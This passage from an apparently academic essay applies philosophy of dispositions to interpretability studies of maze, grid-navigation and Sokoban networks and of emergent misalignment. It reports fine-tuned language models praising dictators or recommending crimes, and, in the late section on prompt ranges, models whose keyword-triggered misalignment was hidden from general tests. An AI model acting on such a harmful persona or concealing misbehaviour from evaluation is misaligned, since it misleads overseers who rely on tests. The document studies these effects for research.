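Instead of combining the circuits' parts, one could take the basis to be the property of having at least one of the listed circuits in working order. This disjunctive property is sufficient because each circuit is sufficient under the settings in question. Minimality by inclusion doesn't apply to it, because it is a condition on the network and not a set of parts. It is, however, a weaker condition than having any particular circuit in working order, much as being red is a weaker condition than being scarlet.

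Mackie's full condition for a house fire is also a list of alternatives, either the short-circuit with whatever else it needs or some other sufficient set of factors. But for Mackie a cause is a factor within one of the alternatives, and it is doubtful that the whole list could be causally operative. A list of thousands of circuits with nothing in common would also conflict with McKitrick's suggestion that only natural properties should count.

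Sometimes a list has a simpler description. For example, "A and B, or A and C, or B and C" is equivalent to "at least two of A, B and C", which captures what the three pairs have in common. The remaining option is to do the same for the circuits, by treating them as samples of one mechanism and describing that mechanism more abstractly than any list of connections.

The copying task is a favourable case. It seems to use the familiar mechanism in which later attention heads use tags left by earlier heads to find the word to copy. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern characteristic of copying belong to the universal core. The connections that vary between conditions come disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

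But the universal core in that model keeps only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, so having heads of the right kind is not sufficient. The description also has to require enough supporting connections for the copied word to reach the output. If "enough" means only "enough for the model to copy correctly", the description is circular. An independent account of what support is needed could make the description sufficient without the unnecessary detail of which connections provide that support. The description would then be minimal in Yablo's sense of proportionality, though not in the sense of having no removable parts.

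More than one abstract description can also fit the same circuit or network. In the exclusive-or network, the neurons in each of the 85 circuits could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. Méloux and colleagues also tested two different procedures for computing exclusive-or, and both perfectly matched the internal states of the same network. A network with only two binary inputs gives researchers few ways to tell such interpretations apart, whereas a copying mechanism has to work on a vast number of sequences. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may differ, but think that anyone who claims the problem disappears in them has to show why.

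They also suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Philosophers of dispositions can also accept several bases. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson held that a disposition is the property of having some suitable basis or other. On that view, a network could have one disposition to copy words and many circuits that qualify as its basis. But they also define a basis as "the" operative sufficient condition, which is hard to reconcile with many circuits if that condition has to be a particular set of parts.

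Li and Subramani also suggest that a circuit might be a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input. This would fit their neuron results, in which the important parts changed from one example to the next. As with the abstract mechanism, we would still need a rule for which variations count as the same circuit.

### Stricter tests and the total basis

Some rival minimal bases exist only because a test covers too few settings. Testing a wider range can reduce them to one. In the four-part network, for example, {A, B, C} replaced the three pairs once the other parts could run at any strength.

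Testing over a wider range of strengths cannot eliminate rival circuits that are redundant. If two parts each add 2 to a total and the network acts whenever the total is at least 2, each part is a minimal circuit, because it is sufficient alone whether the other is on, off or partly on. It is an open question whether rival circuits in language models are more often redundant or of the kind that a wider range would eliminate, because the searches in the Pythia models corrupted the discarded connections and did not vary their strengths.

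The total basis is unique under all of these tests, since only one set contains all the network's weights. Identifying it requires no search, threshold or choice between connections and components. It is sufficient for the behaviour but rarely minimal.

But the total basis is unique because it includes everything. By Li and Subramani's measure, its specificity gap is exactly zero, because it is the same for every task. Their EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks contain only a small fraction of the model's components, yet they are barely more specific, with a gap of 0.7 points.

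## What experiments on goals have localized

Most of the circuits described so far perform narrow tasks, such as choosing a name, copying a word or closing a bracket. Fewer experiments have looked inside networks with goal-directed behaviour, and they have mostly found representations of a network's target or of how the network will reach it. But a network can represent a target without being disposed to pursue it, just as a person can know where a shop is without wanting to go there. So an experiment that finds such a representation may have located the basis of a goal-disposition, or only an input to it.

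### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an early attempt to find a goal inside a network. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, to move through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

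Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The network therefore seems to have two goal-dispositions, and the one for cheese is more likely to prevail when the cheese is near.

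About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely, though not entirely, by representing where the cheese is.

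Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage can redirect the network. When Mini and colleagues set an activation in one of the 11 channels to a large positive value, the network often ignored the real cheese and went towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated a typical probability per step that the network would follow the path to a chosen square. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found. They describe its goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable.

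These edits change where the network goes, but the rest of the network still has to find a route through the walls to the place the channels mark.

The channels can also mark a place that the network does not pursue. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the top-right corner, the network could ignore the marked location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. They also calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not affect how the network pursued cheese. One explanation is that the difference encodes the presence of visible cheese and not how strongly the network is attracted to it, so adding a second copy would do little when the network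 already detects the cheese.

The channels' activations are inputs to later layers, but the weights that make the channels respond to cheese are part of the network. Suppose the earlier layers compute a location t(x) from a maze x, and the later layers choose an action g(x, t(x)). Then g grounds the disposition to go to whatever location t outputs, but the disposition to go to cheese is grounded in t and g together. If t located doors instead, the same g would take the network to doors.

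Mini and colleagues found part of t and tested it by overwriting its values. Locating g would instead require finding parts whose removal stops the network from going to the cheese but leaves the cheese's location marked. If we treat g as a background condition, the 11 channels help explain why the network goes to one place rather than another, but not why it goes to the marked place at all.

### A goal stated in the prompt

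*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar representations in a language model. In its experiments, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigates a grid drawn in text, with one token per cell. The prompt explains the symbols and tells the model to move from A to G in as few steps as possible while avoiding walls.

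Arghal and colleagues first trained probes, small classifiers that read information from activations. A probe on one middle layer could identify the contents of the grid's cells with about 70% accuracy. Its predicted goal location was on average less than two cells from the true one, even on the largest grids. This is evidence that the model represents its target, at least roughly.

They then used activation patching to test whether the model acts on such information. They made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both grids. They kept only the pairs for which the model chose an optimal move in each grid. They patched activations at four places in the text: the whole grid, the cells that differed, and the points just before and just after the model's written reasoning. Patching one layer at a time never changed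 the action in 456 runs, but patching all the layers together always did. The action stayed the same in all 144 control runs, as it should have.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information that determines the action is distributed across layers, not held in any single layer they tested. However, the only layers they tested individually were 7, 15 and 23, and patching one layer might fail even if a fairly small mechanism chooses the move. By layer 15, the tokens after the grid have already received information about the original grid through attention in earlier layers, and patching the grid tokens at layer 15 leaves this information in place. If the patched run also kept the model's original written reasoning, the model could have read its move there. Patching might still reveal a mechanism spread over a few neighbouring layers or a group of attention heads.

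Patching every layer practically replaces either the model's input or its output, so its success does little to narrow down the mechanism that connects them. Arghal and colleagues specify that it worked only at the grid tokens or at the token immediately before the action. Later tokens get their information about the grid from activations at the grid tokens, so replacing those activations at every layer comes close to giving the model the other grid. At the token just before the action, the model converts the activation after the last layer into scores for its next token, so replacing that activation copies the answer from the other run.

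Even if patching one layer had succeeded, the experiment could at most have located the model's representation of where A and G are, not what makes the model pursue G. Both prompts in a pair tell the model to reach G, so patching would miss a push towards G that is the same on both, as it misses part B in the four-part network.

The goal also comes from the prompt, much as the plan for a Valentine's Day party came from a text file. Studying a goal that comes from the weights would require an outcome that the model promotes without being instructed to.

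Arghal and colleagues may have found a learned disposition to collect keys. In some grids they placed a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. They conjecture that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt for these grids also explained how keys open doors, which may account for some of the attraction. They did not trace this behaviour to any part of the model.

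### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC networks learn to play well without a built-in planning procedure. They have three layers, which typically run three times before each move, and they store a set of numbers for each square of the grid. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that one such network has an internal plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead.

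Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read such plans one square at a time. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter a square, and another the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait before its first move, its plans became more accurate the longer it ran.

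To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either. The network normally chooses the short route. They added the vector that a probe associates with "never" at the squares on the short route, and a vector pointing along the long route at the first square of that route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route, with vectors from trained probes and, for comparison, from untrained ones.

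| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An edit counted as a success only if the network still solved the level, so the successful edits changed the plan but left intact the network's disposition to put boxes on targets. This is good evidence that the network has a goal-disposition and not just a fixed routine, since it can reach the same outcome by a route it would not otherwise have taken. But the edited activations are one way of carrying out the goal, not what makes the network pursue it.

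Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further by studying the weights that construct the plan. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network and classified 59 as path channels. When a path channel is active at a square, a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. To test this classification, they erased the values that channels had stored from the previous step and let the channels recompute them from the current view of the board. Erasing the path channels' stored values cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because the same test on 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the rate by 41.3%.

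The network builds its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that pass activation from each square to its neighbours. Some kernels start a path beside a box or a target, and others extend paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles contribute negative values, which the same kernels carry back along a blocked path until the path disappears. If two routes conflict, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until only the stronger route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the weights between the channels for "down" and "right", two competing routes both remained active.

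They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They also think the path activations resemble estimates of how good each move is. These estimates ignore path length, although the network lost a little reward for every step during training. The network still usually prefers short routes because a short path connects a box to a target sooner.

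Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding the basis of a goal-disposition. The path activations change from one board to the next, as the strain in a glass changes from one blow to the next, but the kernels are fixed weights that construct a suitable plan on each board. They include the weights that start paths at targets, without which the same mechanism might lead boxes somewhere else.

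The path channels make up more than half of the network's channels, so this mechanism is not a small circuit. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial and could not find a function for 21 channels. Their experiments are strong evidence that the path channels are operative, but weaker evidence that these channels and the kernels are sufficient, because the other channels kept computing during the main test. The 10.5% loss when those other channels lost their stored values suggests that they contribute too. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting weights, so the design is not peculiar to one network.

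### Small changes with broad effects

Another way to look for the basis of a behaviour is to find the change to the network that produced it. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can have unexpectedly broad effects. A language model fine-tuned on code with security flaws may start praising dictators or recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a broad disposition, though not clearly a goal-disposition, because harmful answers to many different questions need not promote any one outcome. The change to the network that produces it can be small.

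Researchers often fine-tune models with low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix W as it is and add a simpler matrix to it. At rank 1, the new matrix is

W′ = W + uvᵀ,

where u and v are vectors. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts only 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. For an input x, the adapter adds a multiple of u to the output, and the multiple depends on how closely x matches v.

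Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used 6,000 examples of insecure code to train adapters for all the main weight matrices of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions that did not mention code and had another language model judge the answers.

| Rank of adapter | Answers that were coherent and misaligned |
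|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on the same examples, only about 0.3% of answers were misaligned. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens a harmful persona already in the model that sometimes writes such code. On this account, training all the weights can produce the narrow skill directly. The outcome also depends on the examples, since training all the weights on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned.

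The effect of a small adapter also depends on the original model, and training on the same examples may cause broad misbehaviour in one pretrained model and hardly any in another. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment with 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models from the same family, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

The adapter accounts for the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original, but this does not make it the causal basis of the misalignment. Without W, the matrix uvᵀ could not produce a sensible sentence, harmful or otherwise. Similarly, a scratch can make a strong pane of glass fragile and explain why it breaks when an unscratched pane does not, but the fragility depends on both the scratch and the bonding of the surrounding glass. The four altered weights that made Ramsey and colleagues' network accept "Fish have eggs" also had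 that effect only in combination with other weights.

If we compare only copies of one pretrained model, its original weights belong to Mackie's causal field and the adapter is the cause of the misalignment. This is often the right comparison for finding out what went wrong during fine-tuning. But a causal basis in the 1982 sense has to be sufficient for the behaviour, and experiments have shown an adapter to be sufficient only when it is added to the pretrained weights it was trained with.

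Experiments on activations also suggest that much of what produces the misalignment is in the model before fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt calculated a "persona direction" by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Removing this direction from a misaligned model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Adding it to a model that shared only the first model's pretraining raised that model's rate to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

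Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The resulting differences in activations overlapped across four unrelated domains much more than chance would predict. Removing these shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

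Others have obtained similar results by adjusting one direction at a time. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They strengthened single features, which are directions that an automatic method extracts from activations, and an aligned model then gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features could also return misaligned models almost to their normal rates of misaligned answers.

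Nadaf calls the directions necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment, but they are sufficient only when added to a complete language model that is running normally, because the model has to supply the harmful content. The directions therefore seem to play a role similar to that of the cheese-tracking channels. They may represent what kind of speaker the model is imitating, while the rest of the model determines what that speaker would write. They are also not specific to broad misalignment, since removing them during fine-tuning also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training examples.

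Nadaf also tried to remove the misalignment by editing weights after training, but it survived all three kinds of edit. In the clearest case, misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the activity that carried it had re-formed within the directions the edit had cleared. Knowing which directions affect a behaviour was therefore not enough to find weights whose removal would eliminate it.

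Steering a model away from a persona direction during training can even make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training all of a model's weights on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. They suggest that the persona was only part of a more distributed solution in this case. Nadaf used a different training method, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that the direction's causal role depends on how the model was trained.

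Researchers also dispute whether strengthening a persona is the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning both shifts the model from one persona to another and collapses its representation of personas. If so, a single direction would account for only part of the change.

### From one set of prompts to varied circumstances

A circuit that reproduces goal-directed behaviour perfectly on the inputs researchers test might still not be a basis for the goal-disposition, because the disposition covers a whole range C of circumstances. If the circuit is sufficient on the tested inputs, the network promotes the outcome for all of them when the rest of the network is in the tested settings, but it might not do so elsewhere in C. If the tested inputs make up 5% of C, for example, the circuit might promote the outcome in only 5% of C, which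 is hardly enough for the disposition.

Testing more inputs of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. In the maze network's training mazes, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so mostly the same moves led to both. A circuit that only moved the agent toward the corner could therefore have scored well as a circuit for finding cheese. Telling the two apart requires mazes with the cheese somewhere else. Drori's pronoun circuits had the same weakness, and many of them failed when both people had the same gender.

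Intervening on a goal representation in one set of circumstances has similar limits. Mini and colleagues could redirect the maze network more easily to squares near its usual path to the top-right corner than to squares further away. Bush and colleagues made each of their two sets of 200 Sokoban levels by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs. Their results are good evidence about how the network chooses between a short and a long route, but the levels cover only a small part of Sokoban's variety.

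A narrow set of prompts can also hide a disposition. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on models that were misaligned only when certain keywords or contexts appeared. Training on harmless examples, either mixed into the original data or added afterward, hid the misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their original training. A researcher who used only general prompts could find a circuit that was sufficient for harmless answers and miss the harmful disposition.

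One way to cover a wider range of circumstances is to find the parts the network needs in each and take their union, as Vigouroux and Sharkey did for CSS code. For a goal-disposition, the circumstances should include some in which rival goals would lead to different actions. Researchers should then test the union on circumstances they did not use to find it.

Another way is to explain the behaviour from the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations based on the causal effects of activations in one prompt hold only for that prompt, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input. The kernels that extend paths in their network are the same on every Sokoban board. But understanding a mechanism does not guarantee that it will succeed on every board. The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and it solved a 40 × 40 level only after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied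 the weights of those kernels by 1.4 to keep longer paths stable.
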